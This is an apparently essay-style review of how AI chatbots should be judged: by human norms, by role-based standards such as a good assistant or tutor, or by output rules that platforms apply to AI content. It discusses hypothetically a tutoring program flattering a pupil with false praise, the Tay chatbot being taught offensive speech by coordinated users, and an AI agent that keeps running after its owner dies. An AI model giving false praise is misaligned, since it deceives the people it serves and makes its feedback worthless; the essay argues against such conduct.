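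The remedies Taylor and colleagues propose are also human norms. They want developers to let users consent to less moderation, as some search engines do for sensitive content, and to support models that reflect the values of particular communities. They add that some communities may not want a model at all. Someone who defends the projection of norms can accept all these proposals. Developers would still have to choose a default for users who haven't consented to anything, and the argument about decency would probably continue over that default.

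Some of the artists missed older image generators, whose pictures one artist described as "messed up and mushy". When she asked DALL-E 3 for a badly drawn catfish, it only used larger brush strokes. People value a polished picture partly because polish shows skill and care. A program can polish every picture without extra effort, so its polish shows neither, and a standard that made sense for human painters may make less sense for machines. But a taste for failed or clumsy work is also a human taste. Taylor and colleagues point out that people have long enjoyed films in queer camp that are so earnestly bad that they become good.

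### Should a machine resemble us at all?

In *After Alignment*, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton (2023) objects to the aim of making AI reflect people's image of themselves, which he calls "Reflectionism". He thinks that popular debate about AI contradicts itself, because people discussing AI ethics object that AI merely reflects society, including its prejudices, while people discussing alignment object that AI departs dangerously from human values. Bratton suggests that both can be right only if alignment runs in two directions, meaning that AI should adapt to social norms and society should adapt to what AI reveals and makes possible.

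Bratton's model for the second direction is an instrument such as the telescope, which let people see distant things and also changed their idea of where they were. Climate science is a more recent example, since nobody could have formed the modern idea of climate change without sensors and supercomputer simulations. He expects AI to bring similar shocks and thinks culture will have to adjust to them.

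An AI that fits present values too closely might never deliver such shocks. Bratton calls this "alignment overfitting", after the statistical term for a model that matches its examples so closely that it does badly on anything new. One of his examples, which would have been familiar to the queer artists, is "prudish AI's" that can say nothing meaningful about sex and violence, although both played a critical role in the evolution of animal intelligence. But he accepts that AI partly reflects the cultures that produced it, and he supports alignment as a practical way of making machines do what people intend.

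Eryk Salvaggio takes nearly the opposite view of what language models are in Cybernetic Forests' *Searching for Posthumanist AI*. He was answering writers, including the scientist Michael Levin, who had compared AI to a newly discovered form of life. Salvaggio shares the wish to move people from the centre of things and give the health of forests and rivers equal weight. But he denies that language models help with this, because they consist of human writing and of decisions people at companies made to sell a product. People have to stretch their own ideas to understand an octopus or a dog, which has a mind of its own, but he argues that in a language model they mostly meet their own stories again. He also warns that anyone who treats AI as a life form may stop asking who is accountable for its design.

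Salvaggio's warning about accountability is a good reply to anyone who wants society to defer to AI as an independent intelligence. If a chatbot can hardly discuss sex, for example, that probably reflects a company's policy rather than a discovery about minds. But the human origin of a text doesn't show that the standards of human conversation suit it. People compile telephone directories, yet standards of politeness don't apply to them. An alien origin wouldn't make human standards unsuitable either. Even if language models turned out to work in thoroughly non-human ways, as Bratton thinks they partly do, their answers could still mislead or insult human readers.

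The telescope example also supports Bratton's argument less than he needs. Astronomers could accept what the telescope showed because they could repeat the observations and check the calculations. They gave up some beliefs by relying on standards of evidence they already had or improved along the way. Suppose a model analyses hospital records and finds that patients do better if they stop taking a common tablet early. If the finding holds up, doctors should change their advice, but they would need trials and statistics to tell whether it was a discovery or a mistake. Bratton therefore has a good argument against training models to repeat whatever people currently believe, but a weaker one against the standards people use to correct their beliefs.

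### Partners that don't understand

In *Answer engines and other communication partners*, the sociologist Elena Esposito asks what kind of communication language models take part in, setting aside whether they are intelligent. People communicate through a search engine with whoever wrote the pages it finds, but they communicate with a chatbot itself, because in many cases nobody had ever formulated the answer it gives. In her view, the chatbot produces these answers without understanding anything.

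Esposito, in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, follows the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who rejected the common idea that communication passes a thought from one mind to another. For Luhmann, the readers of an article never receive the author's thoughts. They use the words to form their own, which depend on their interests and history, and communication succeeds if they can do so. On this account, a partner without thoughts can still contribute to communication, as long as people can form thoughts from what it produces.

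If Esposito is right, some familiar standards don't apply to machine text. A chatbot that gives a false answer can't be lying, because it has no belief to misrepresent, and its apology can't be insincere in the way a person's can. People would have to judge the output by what a reader can do with it. Esposito adds that invented facts, usually called *hallucinations*, are not malfunctions, because the system has to answer even when its data are inadequate and can't check its answer against the world. She gives a similar explanation for answers that carry out a task in a way nobody wanted, such as a proposal to prevent workplace injuries by closing every factory.

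Esposito traces such failures to the three human sources that guide a model: its training data, the user's request and the later tuning to human values. Nobody can fully coordinate the three in advance. For example, tuning meant to produce racially balanced pictures can conflict with a request for a picture of Nazi officials. When the result is bad, it may help to ask which source went wrong or whether the sources conflicted, because the answer can point to a person who could do something about it.

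Luhmann's test of success is too weak to replace the standards that are dropped. The shoe shop's customer easily formed a thought from the chatbot's sentence, but she lost the price of a pair of boots because of it. A swindler's letter also passes this test. Saying that hallucinations are an unavoidable result of how the systems work doesn't help much either, because people call every wrong diagnosis an error even though no doctor can avoid them all.

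Esposito offers a better standard when she observes that people expect different things from different communication partners. They mind inaccuracy less in a comedian than in a doctor, and dullness less in a legal adviser than in a friend. She expects the same to hold for specialised chatbots, which means that human standards still apply, but according to the role a program plays. Users can also choose where a system looks for information, and Esposito notes that PubMed, a database of medical research, is usually a better source than Reddit for a medical question. She accepts that bias is inevitable and that the new kind of communication needs its own controls and criteria, which in her view do not yet exist.

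### The missing baseline

Judging an answer wrong requires some idea of what a right answer would be. In early 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini Advanced for a picture of a German soldier in 1943, and the results included a Black man and an Asian woman in Nazi uniforms. Some critics blamed the instructions Google added to users' requests and said it should have kept the system neutral. Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models*, reply that Google had no neutral system to keep.

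They compare generative AI with internet providers and search engines. An internet provider has a fairly clear neutral baseline, which is to pass on all data without favouring any of it. People disagree about whether providers should always do this, but they know what a departure would look like. A search engine has no such baseline, because its purpose is to rank pages, and there is no neutral way to decide, for example, which of two cat videos is cuter. A generative system is even harder to judge because its possible outputs are practically infinite.

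Removing Google's added instructions wouldn't have made Gemini neutral, according to Grimmelmann and colleagues. If a model without such instructions shows nearly every doctor as a white man, that result reflects the developer's choice of training pictures, which may misrepresent the medical profession. Even the uncontroversial instructions that developers add express preferences. Databricks, for example, reportedly told its model DBRX to answer simple questions briefly and complex ones thoroughly.

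One alternative is to judge the system by what its users want. But a person who asks for a picture of a doctor may have a stereotype in mind or want to see how varied doctors really are, which a picture of one doctor can't show. Grimmelmann and colleagues conclude that the goals of generative AI have to be "chosen, not found".

They also give the best reply to their own argument, which is that a specific application often does have a baseline. An AI history tutor that shows racially diverse Nazi soldiers has failed at its job, even if a pupil asked for them. A baseline is hardest to find for a general-purpose chatbot, whose job is only to hold conversations and for which they see no complete list of criteria for success.

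The argument refutes claims of neutrality, but social norms have never depended on neutrality. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is arbitrary too, and people still hold drivers to it. People also have no complete list of criteria for a good conversation, but they can recognise a rude remark because they usually know who is talking to whom, and why. A general-purpose chatbot often lacks this information, though it can sometimes get it by asking. A few standards can be applied with very little of it. For example, a false statement about refunds is wrong whether the customer wanted a chatty or a formal answer, unless she asked for a story.

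### What each objection rejects

Most of these objections are to the particular human norms selected. The *Ulysses* test shows, at most, that a norm for confidential documents spoiled a novel, and the queer artists were making art with a system that applied office norms. In both cases, another human norm would have served better. According to the missing-baseline argument, no selection is neutral, so developers have to defend whichever norms they select. The question about an outside standard is different because it concerns whether a norm can be expressed in numbers at all.

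Bratton rejects more than a selection of human norms, since he denies that human norms as they stand should be the final standard. But he wants AI to learn from culture and culture to learn from AI, so he doesn't reject human norms altogether.

On Esposito's account, a chatbot can't meet norms that require something of the speaker's mind, such as sincerity, good faith or remorse, whichever community they come from. If it understands nothing, new raters or better rules won't change that. The artists' complaint about polish is a milder case, because polish matters partly for what it shows about the person who made the picture. This limit matters little for the sentence about the boots, which is false whoever or whatever produced it. It matters more for a letter of condolence. The bereaved usually want to know that somebody is sorry, even if a chatbot might word the letter better than most people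 would.

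## Standards drawn from the role a system plays

When a bank writes to bereaved people about closing an account, they expect it to get the name right and not to use the letter to sell them anything, but they don't expect it to feel sorrow. What people expect of a letter depends on the sender's role in their lives, and sometimes hardly at all on the sender's feelings. A *role-based standard* is a norm that comes from a role, such as tutor, bank clerk or assistant. Several groups of philosophers and AI researchers want to judge chatbots by these standards rather than by what raters like or how closely the output resembles human speech.

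### Why preferences are a poor stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue at length for role-based standards in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They first argue against what they call *preferentism*, a cluster of views on which preferences adequately represent human values and an AI system should satisfy those preferences as far as it can.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first object that a preference contains very little information. It may mean that a person tends to choose one option over another, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered, and it doesn't record why. Suppose a patient prefers a short answer about her tablets to a long one. She may value brevity, or she may have found the long answer patronising. These reasons predict different choices next time, so a model trained only on the choice can't reliably predict the next one. Zhi-Xuan and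 colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, which involve concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and health. Philosophers call such concepts *thick* because they describe a thing as well as evaluating it, unlike a thin concept such as "better".

Some choices also resist scoring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. A standard argument in philosophy shows why a single score r can't represent her view. If the two options were equal, a slightly better version of one of them would have to win:

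r(move) = r(stay) and r(move with a small pay rise) > r(move), so r(move with a small pay rise) > r(stay)

But a small pay rise probably wouldn't settle the matter for her. So any numbers a reward model assigns will represent her as having a preference, or an indifference, that she doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides, perhaps with some comparisons unresolved.

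Preferences also change. People get used to what is available to them, learn new facts, and sometimes set out to change what they care about, for instance by taking up an art form to learn to appreciate it. A system could account for new facts by aiming at what a user would want if she were better informed. This doesn't help when her values themselves change, because neither the earlier nor the later values are better informed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the training signal stays fixed once developers have collected the ratings, so the model keeps optimising for those ratings as its users and the world change.

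These arguments are weaker objections to training on human ratings than they appear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people can usually trade one value against another, so a single score may be enough. They also argue that a contractor who judges whether an answer follows an instruction, or whether it is harmful, is judging how good the answer is *of its kind*, and that ratings are therefore not mostly reports of preference. In the same way, a judge at a dog show can rank a poodle above a beagle that she would rather take home. On this reading, developers have already been training models on the norms of a role, though they describe those norms as preferences.

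If that is right, the ratings are better evidence for the learning claim than a record of tastes would be. But this interpretation depends on the instructions raters received. InstructGPT's contractors judged two different kinds of goodness, because their priorities changed between training and evaluation. A rater told only to pick the better answer may be judging by no particular standard.

### The good assistant, and who has to agree

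Once developers accept that they are teaching a role, they have to say which one. For a self-driving car, much of the answer is in the rules of the road. For a general-purpose chatbot, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant:

- doesn't presume to know what the user wants, or carry her preferences over from one setting to another without good reason;
- helps her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, without claiming to know which is best;
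- looks to the values behind her requests, and lets those values change without steering them;
- respects other people too, for example by refusing to harm them on her behalf.

An assistant of this kind would help the would-be emigrant find out about wages and press freedom, and would leave the decision to her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to settle the details collectively, but not by counting preferences. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. The count is a fine measure of their enjoyment, but the copyright holders have a claim that a majority of users can't simply outvote. One remedy would be to give copyright holders a veto. For judgements of harm, developers could choose raters from the people the harm would affect most, since other raters may not notice an antisemitic trope.

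Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a general *contractualist* proposal that systems should follow standards that the people affected have agreed on, or that none of them could reasonably reject. They see practical advantages in this. No developer has to be an impartial benefactor of humanity, and ordinary people can debate a rule more easily than the details of a model's training. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, uses a hospital as an example of what pooling would lose. Nurses and physicians both accept principles such as autonomy and justice, but nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and speak up for her, while physicians may learn to focus on diagnosis and treatment. A model trained on the average of their ratings might suit neither profession.

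People may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can then use norms that people *would* agree on, and that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. They hope that people will at least negotiate minimum standards for systems that do affect outsiders, and they rightly point out that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank all possible outcomes. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is less convincing, because somebody has to work out what absent people would have accepted, and that will often be the developer. It is also hard to say which uses affect nobody else, since even a chatbot that helps a user complain about her neighbour affects the neighbour.

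### How groups could teach a model their own norms

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expects less agreement. Leibo's team think societies hold together despite deep and lasting disagreements about values because norms and institutions keep conflict under control. They therefore don't look for a single standard for all chatbots. They think a general chatbot often sounds like a corporate helpline because it knows so little about the situation that bland language is safest. It can't tell, for example, whether the user is alone or in front of a crowd.

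Their definition of a norm starts with convention, a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If everybody's memories of people saying "hello" changed to memories of people saying "duck duck duck", people would start greeting each other that way. A norm exists when strangers across a society share a convention of approving or disapproving that encourages some behaviour or discourages the alternative. Sanctions need not burden anyone, so gossip about an absent person counts. Unlike in Bicchieri's account, a norm follower needs no beliefs about what others expect of her, so a machine could more easily come under a norm in this sense.

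Leibo's team distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones. An *explicit norm* has a standard wording that the whole community uses, as a law or a proverb does. With an *implicit norm*, people recognise a breach but have no agreed statement of the rule. Examples include how close to stand to someone in conversation and how much to tip. The two kinds can conflict, as on a road where the posted limit is 65 miles per hour but other drivers expect 75. Explicit norms are easier to change on purpose, but the ones short enough to remember tend to be too crude for complicated cases.

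The distinction also applies to the ways of controlling a model. A system prompt contains explicit norms, while any training that changes the model's weights instils implicit ones. Constitutional AI combines the two, because people write the principles and the model is then trained to follow them. This suggests that the two methods suit different norms. A written rule can ban obscenity from an app, but a model would have to learn from examples how rude a joke may be in a particular comedy club.

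Groups could do much of this work themselves. A developer would supply a general model with basic legal and safety safeguards, and communities and app makers would each adapt their own copy. A comedy-writing assistant for a religiously conservative country would differ from one for a secular country, and both would differ from an assistant for kindergarten teachers. Members could keep correcting their copy as they used it. They might reprimand the bot, or reprimand each other where the software can detect it. The software could also learn from moderators' records of whom they banned and why.

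Leibo's team foresee several problems. A well-behaved bot benefits every member of a forum, so each has a reason to leave the correcting to others. Users can also corrupt a bot deliberately, as they did in 2016 with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that a coordinated group taught to speak offensively. A partial remedy is to delay any newly learned norm until it has passed safety tests. An extremist network might instruct its copy of a model to deny the Holocaust, and the team offer no general rule for when the original model's supplier should step in. They hope competition will reward communities with decent norms, but this works only if people can easily leave a bad one, and people with friends in a community often can't.

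The theory explains what a group treats as appropriate, which its proponents acknowledge may be unjust. People once considered slavery appropriate, and offices still tend to leave their least rewarding chores to women. A community that trains a model on its own reactions will pass such norms on to the model. The queer artists who ran into office standards of decency might well benefit from a model of their own, but another community's model might harm the people that community jokes about. Deciding whether a model should adopt a local norm at all requires a further standard, such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test of whether those affected could reasonably reject the norm.

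### Whether human roles carry over

Knowing a system's role helps only if people want the norms of that role to apply to a machine. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) approaches this question with a theory of relationships between two people, in which each type of relationship calls for or rules out four kinds of cooperation. The table lists these four kinds, each with a difficulty that Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues raise in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*.

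| Kind of cooperation | What it involves | Difficulty if one partner is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Supporting someone's welfare without expecting a return | On most accounts the AI has no welfare, so care may go only one way |
| Hierarchy | One partner having authority over the other | People may not want to give an AI authority |
| Transaction | Exchanging benefits | A company stands between the partners |
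| Mating | Romance, sex and commitment | People may find it unnatural or inauthentic |

The same words can satisfy one relationship's norms and break another's. Earp and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and recommends looking for other resources. This looks like a fault in a mental health app, but it might look like a sensible limit in a maths tutor or a financial adviser.

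The example is convincing about the app but less so about the tutor. A human maths tutor who heard this from a pupil would be wrong to offer therapy, but also wrong to go straight back to fractions. She would probably make sure somebody suitable knew. Her role limits what she should do herself, but she is still subject to a more general norm of decency, which a machine tutor held only to the norms of tutoring would miss.

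Earp and colleagues also stress that a relationship with a chatbot involves a third party, the company that provides the chatbot and shapes what it does. A human friend usually has no employer who decides how she talks to her friends. A chatbot also never gets tired, so it can listen very patiently. But a human friend's limits can be good for people by leading them to seek company elsewhere, and Earp and colleagues warn that social chatbots may encourage unhealthy dependence.

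Reinecke and colleagues surveyed 432 American adults, a sample representative by gender, to find out which norms people would carry over. Participants imagined a world ten years ahead that includes AI agents and considered seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Depending on the condition, the partners were two humans or a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants rated how far each partner should or should not act according to each of the four kinds of cooperation.

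Norms of care and mating carried over least. Participants strongly endorsed them between human friends or romantic partners, but often resisted them when one of the two was an AI. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly all the relationships, even where the human had the junior role. For example, they thought a human student should have the same authority as an AI teacher. Every kind of norm carried over in part, as did the norms for every relationship.

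Reinecke and colleagues report the direction of these shifts but not their size. They give statistics only for two comparisons in which the human and AI versions received similar ratings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic they used is the largest gap between the two versions, at any point on the scale, in the share of people who gave that rating or a lower one. It runs from 0 for identical sets of ratings to 1 for sets with no overlap. For romance between teacher and student, which participants rejected in both versions, it was 0.08, a gap of at most 8 percentage points. For transaction between romantic partners, it was 0.15. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this does not show that people's views were the same.

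Describing the AI as superintelligent may have affected the answers about authority. Someone who doesn't want to take orders from a superintelligence might not mind a homework program telling her to redo a sum. The participants were also predicting how they would view relationships that most of them had presumably never had. Still, social norms depend on what people expect of each other, so the results are some evidence that a norm of deferring to an AI teacher doesn't yet exist, at least in the United States.

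### How developers rewrite the role

Developers already write roles for their models in published codes of conduct. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic suggests that its model Claude consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its place, and then adjust for how its situation differs. For instance, Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to, and it talks to a huge number of people.

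Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than most people hold each other. Many people think it kind to say they love a present they dislike, but Claude should not tell even white lies like this, though it may keep its opinion to itself. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude talks with a great many people, so a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

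OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Its 2025 editions tell the assistant not to mislead the user by default, either by saying something untrue or by withholding information that would materially change her understanding. They also tell it to give constructive criticism rather than praise when a user asks for feedback. A user can override the honesty default with an explicit instruction. This sounds more permissive than Anthropic's rule, but may differ little in practice, because Anthropic's rule covers only sincere assertions and so allows fiction and role-play. People make the same exception for actors and for friends who agree to play a game.

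In other respects, the role differs in kind from a human one. A business that uses Claude can give it another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Human roles have little need for a rule against posing as another kind of being, but some lawmakers now want one for machines. Anthropic also asks less of Claude than a patient would expect of her doctor. Businesses can restrict what Claude will discuss, as long as Claude tells users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

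Researchers have revised the rules of conversation in a similar way. In the 1970s the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people expect each other to follow four maxims in conversation: quantity (say as much as is needed and no more), quality (say only what you believe true and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling et al., 2024) keeps all four for conversations with an AI and adds two. *Benevolence* concerns producing or engaging with harmful content. *Transparency* concerns recognising the limits of one's knowledge and abilities, and being open about one's intentions.

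Grice was explaining how listeners work out what a speaker means, so he could leave harmful speech to other norms. He also had less need for a maxim about limits, because people can usually guess roughly what a stranger knows from her job, her age or her hesitation. A chatbot gives few such clues and can sound just as fluent when it makes something up as when it is right. The additions therefore state some expectations that human listeners could mostly take for granted. Miehling and colleagues also found that language models seem to rank some principles above others, which affects how accurately they interpret the maxims.

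### A tutor asked to praise poor work

Suppose a fifteen-year-old has written a history essay that puts several events in the wrong order. The night before it is due, she pastes it into a tutoring program and writes, "Please just tell me it's good."

A program that aimed only to satisfy her preference would praise the essay. Raters might also reward praise if asked only which reply they liked better. If asked which reply was better *tutoring*, they would be more likely to choose one that mentioned the order of events.

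A human tutor might still tell a white lie. She may know that the pupil is close to giving up, that it is too late to change the essay, and that they can go over the dates next week. She would be putting care first for one evening, and many people would forgive her. Any tutor pays a price for doing this often, because her praise then tells her pupils less. Suppose half of all essays are good, and a tutor praises every good essay and a fraction w of the weak ones. The chance that a praised essay is good is then

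0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5w) = 1 / (1 + w)

If she never praises weak work, the chance is 100%. It falls to 67% if she praises half of the weak essays. If she praises all of them, it is 50%, which the pupil could have assumed without asking.

A human tutor can limit this harm by lying rarely and only to pupils she knows well. If a program tells every discouraged pupil the same white lie, pupils may soon learn that its praise is worthless. That is a good reason to hold it to a stricter standard of honesty than a person, whether or not it can care about anyone. But the argument from scale also applies to tactlessness, since a program that crushes discouraged pupils will crush a great many of them, so it has to meet a high standard of tact as well.

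The two don't conflict much here. The program can say that the opening paragraph is lively, if it is, and that moving two paragraphs would fix the worst problem in ten minutes. It can decline to give an overall verdict, as long as it doesn't imply a favourable one. If the pupil had written a poem for fun and asked to hear only what worked, the program could mention only that, because the pupil would know that its silence about the rest wasn't approval.

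The test of agreement gives a similar result. The pupil wants praise at eleven at night. But if she, her parents and her teacher had discussed the program's standards at the start of term, they could probably all have accepted honest comments, perhaps with a setting for bluntness, while none of them could easily have accepted meaningless praise.

However, the program doesn't take over all of a teacher's role. A teacher can make the pupil rewrite the essay. If people think as Reinecke and colleagues' participants did, the program may recommend a rewrite, but only the school may require one.

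### Who settles what the role requires

The example was fairly easy because the program was a tutor, whereas nobody has ever held the job of general assistant. A human secretary has an employer, working hours and a limited range of tasks. In one evening, a chatbot's user may ask for help with a dosage, a breakup message and an essay, which call for a pharmacist, a friend and a tutor. The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe respects the user's values, but this doesn't settle whether the assistant should praise the essay of a user who values both encouragement and the truth.

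One reply is to build more specialised systems. As the theory of appropriateness points out, someone who opens a comedy-writing app has already shown what sort of language she wants. Li likewise suggests treating AI systems more like purpose-built tools, which wouldn't claim to suit every setting. Grimmelmann and colleagues observe that a specific application often has a baseline even though a general chatbot lacks one. But many people use a general chatbot because it handles many kinds of task. When the chatbot can't find out which role a user needs, it has to rely on standards that the possible roles share. For example, the rule against making up facts applies to a pharmacist, a friend and a tutor, even though they may differ about tact.

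A second objection is that a developer can rewrite a chatbot's role between one version and the next, and its commercial interests may differ from its users'. By contrast, patients, courts, professional bodies and doctors themselves have all shaped what a doctor owes her patients, usually slowly and in public. Leibo's team give the example of a companion chatbot that mirrors its user's opinions, which pleases the customer but may also make extreme opinions seem normal. They recount the case of a man who spent six months trading racist memes with a friend, at first to shock each other, and came to believe them. A chatbot could as easily have taken the friend's place. They suggest that companions should represent the norms of the wider society as well as the user's wishes, and lightly reprove a user who breaks those norms, though they recognise that people may question a machine's right to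 do so.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that developers shouldn't write the role alone. Some evidence suggests that wider participation would change the result. Li cites work by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules and produced ones that differed from the developers' own. She also warns that participation puts the burden on the communities. Those with the time and organisation to take part could get models that suit them, while others might be left with the developer's default.

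A community might also make accountability part of a system's role. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats being a person as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. Courts already do something like this with ships. If a ship causes damage and its owner is far away or hard to identify, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its funds without first deciding whether it was conscious.

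This would make the authority claim partly a matter of decision, because a system would be answerable to a norm once a community had set up a way of holding it to account. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that losing its funds isn't bad *for* the program. Arrest isn't bad for a ship either, but it puts pressure on owners who want their ship back. An AI without an owner has nobody to pressure in this way. Seizing its funds would compensate the victim, but it would deter further harm only if the program acted to protect its money.

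People can hold the company behind the tutoring program responsible, so they don't need to punish the software itself. A school that buys the program can require honest feedback in the contract and cancel if the program flatters its pupils. A pupil who pastes her essay into a free general chatbot at home has no such contract, and the chatbot plays the role its developer wrote unless she gives it other instructions.

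## Standards for the content and for those who release it

Under an *output-based standard*, people judge content or its effects regardless of what the producer meant. For example, a school can cancel its contract with a flattering tutoring program without deciding whether the program meant its praise. The school only needs to know that the praise was false and which company to blame. People can therefore agree on such a standard even if they disagree about whether a model asserts anything. They still have to decide whether machine-made content needs its own rules, and who is responsible for it when nobody chose the words.

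### The case for the same rules

Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argue in *Moderating Synthetic Content* that platforms should treat identical posts alike, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. Their example is a real answer from Google's search engine: according to geologists at UC Berkeley, you should eat at least one small rock a day. Suppose one person writes and posts this sentence, and another copies it from a chatbot and posts it. Readers who don't know where the sentences came from are equally likely to believe them or to take them as jokes. Moderators remove a post because of the harm it may do, and that harm doesn't depend on how the post was written.

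Fisher and colleagues reject two alternatives, one of which is to ban all synthetic content. A ban would deprive people of useful and beautiful things, and platforms couldn't enforce it because they are bad at detecting synthetic content. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 1,000 posts are machine-made and a detector classifies each kind correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 95 machine-made posts and 45 human ones, so nearly a third of the flagged posts would be flagged wrongly.

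The other option is to write special rules for AI content, as several platforms have done. Fisher and colleagues find these rules arbitrary where they punish AI content more harshly than identical human content, and also too narrow. Meta's former policy on manipulated media covered only videos that showed people saying words they hadn't said. A policy against misleading content also doesn't cover an antisemitic cartoon that nobody takes for a photograph. To close all such gaps, a platform would have to duplicate all its rules for AI, so it would be simpler to apply the existing rules to all content.

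### Scale, provenance and impersonation

Fisher and colleagues accept that generative AI makes harmful content far more common, but they think this calls for better enforcement of the same rules. Each lie is wrong for the same reason however many there are, but a rule works less well as the number grows. A platform that catches 95% of dangerous posts lets through 50 out of 1,000, and if cheap software raises the total to 100,000, it lets through 5,000.

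Some harms also come only from quantity. A thousand invented restaurant reviews, each mild and plausible, can mislead diners even though a moderator would see nothing wrong with any one of them. Fisher and colleagues answer a similar worry by pointing out that human content can distort people's view of the world too. Somebody who sees only videos of students protesting will get the wrong idea of students, even if every video is authentic. This is a good answer, and it suggests that platforms could limit how much any account posts, whoever runs it, which in practice would mostly restrict machines.

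The source of a post can still matter under neutral rules. People reading an essay that denies human-caused climate change want to know whether an oil lobbyist, a climatologist or a chatbot wrote it. A fake recording of a politician may be dangerous while people think it is real and harmless satire once it is labelled. With text, a label can have the opposite effect, since many readers expect a chatbot's factual answers to be true. Fisher and colleagues therefore want moderators to consider what the person who posted the text was doing with it. Someone might share the advice about rocks to mock the chatbot rather than to endorse the advice. A label does little to help the victim of an intimate deepfake, a realistic fake sexual image of a real person, because the image can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

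Impersonation is a harder case for the same-rules view. Existing rules can cover fakes of real people. X, for example, already prohibited intimate images with somebody else's face digitally added. These rules work less well for an account that passes for a person who has never existed. Human users also use invented names, but their readers are right to assume they are dealing with a human being. Fisher and colleagues accept that people have an interest in genuine human contact, and that a platform may ban bots or remove undeclared ones. They treat this as a question about behaviour, not content. That seems reasonable, but it means a platform could accept their whole argument and still have a rule that applies only to machines.

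Their argument also allows a platform to remove a borderline post by a bot that it would leave up if a person had written it. In their view, a platform that respects free speech should remove only *wrongfully* harmful posts, those the speaker had a duty not to post. A person who fairly criticises a politician, for example, isn't at fault if an unhinged listener then attacks the politician. A bot has no such duties, any more than a shark does, but it also has no right to speak, so the platform only has to weigh the audience's interest in seeing the post against the harm. The duties fall on whoever built the tool or opened the account.

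### What platforms have written down

Many large platforms have adopted something close to the same-rules view. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the published policies of 40 popular platforms, 20 from an earlier study of content moderation and 20 from a ranking of the most visited websites. The platforms include Facebook, TikTok and Reddit, as well as art sites such as DeviantArt and pornography sites such as Pornhub.

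Between April and June 2025, the researchers used a program to collect every page on these sites that mentioned AI, which came to 2,518 pages. After discarding irrelevant material, they had 431 passages from 29 platforms. One researcher developed categories using about 30% of the passages, then two researchers applied them to all the passages and settled disagreements by discussion. They didn't calculate how often they had agreed before the discussion, so it is hard to tell how much the categories depended on their judgement.

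Of the 40 platforms studied, 27 (68%) had explicit rules or measures for AI content. The table shows how many platforms took each approach.

| Approach to AI content | Platforms, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Applying existing content rules to it | 25 |
| Requiring or encouraging disclosure, or adding labels | 18 |
| Helping users recognise, control or responsibly share it | 17 |
| Restricting the output of the platform's own AI tools | 14 |
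| Limiting how users earn money from it | 6 |
| Limiting posts that break no other rule | 5 |

Most platforms apply their existing rules to AI content, nearly half add rules about disclosure, and only one in eight restricts AI content that would be acceptable if a person had made it. Only nine platforms define AI content, and their definitions differ. TikTok includes anything that machine learning has generated or modified, whereas Pixiv, a Japanese art site, includes only works made entirely or mostly by AI.

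These figures describe what platforms publish, which may differ from what they do. They also come from a single period in 2025, and smaller sites may have quite different rules.

### A community that wants only human answers

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, is one of the five platforms with additional limits. It bans AI-generated and AI-assisted text everywhere except in users' descriptions of themselves. Its main reason, quoted by Gao and colleagues, is that anyone who wanted an answer from an AI could easily have got one already. That would apply even to a correct answer. The site also mentions the risk of invented facts.

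This rule isn't about harm, so it doesn't fit Fisher and colleagues' argument well. Somebody who enters a shop-bought cake in a baking contest hasn't endangered anyone, and the judges may like the cake, but she has broken a rule that gives the contest its point. Stack Overflow could object to a good machine-written answer on the same grounds. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, bans the use of chatbots to write reviews, even for a first draft. A more familiar norm may be enough here, since a review normally implies that its writer has eaten at the restaurant, and a chatbot never has. But Yelp's ban also covers a diner who ate there and wanted help with her sentences.

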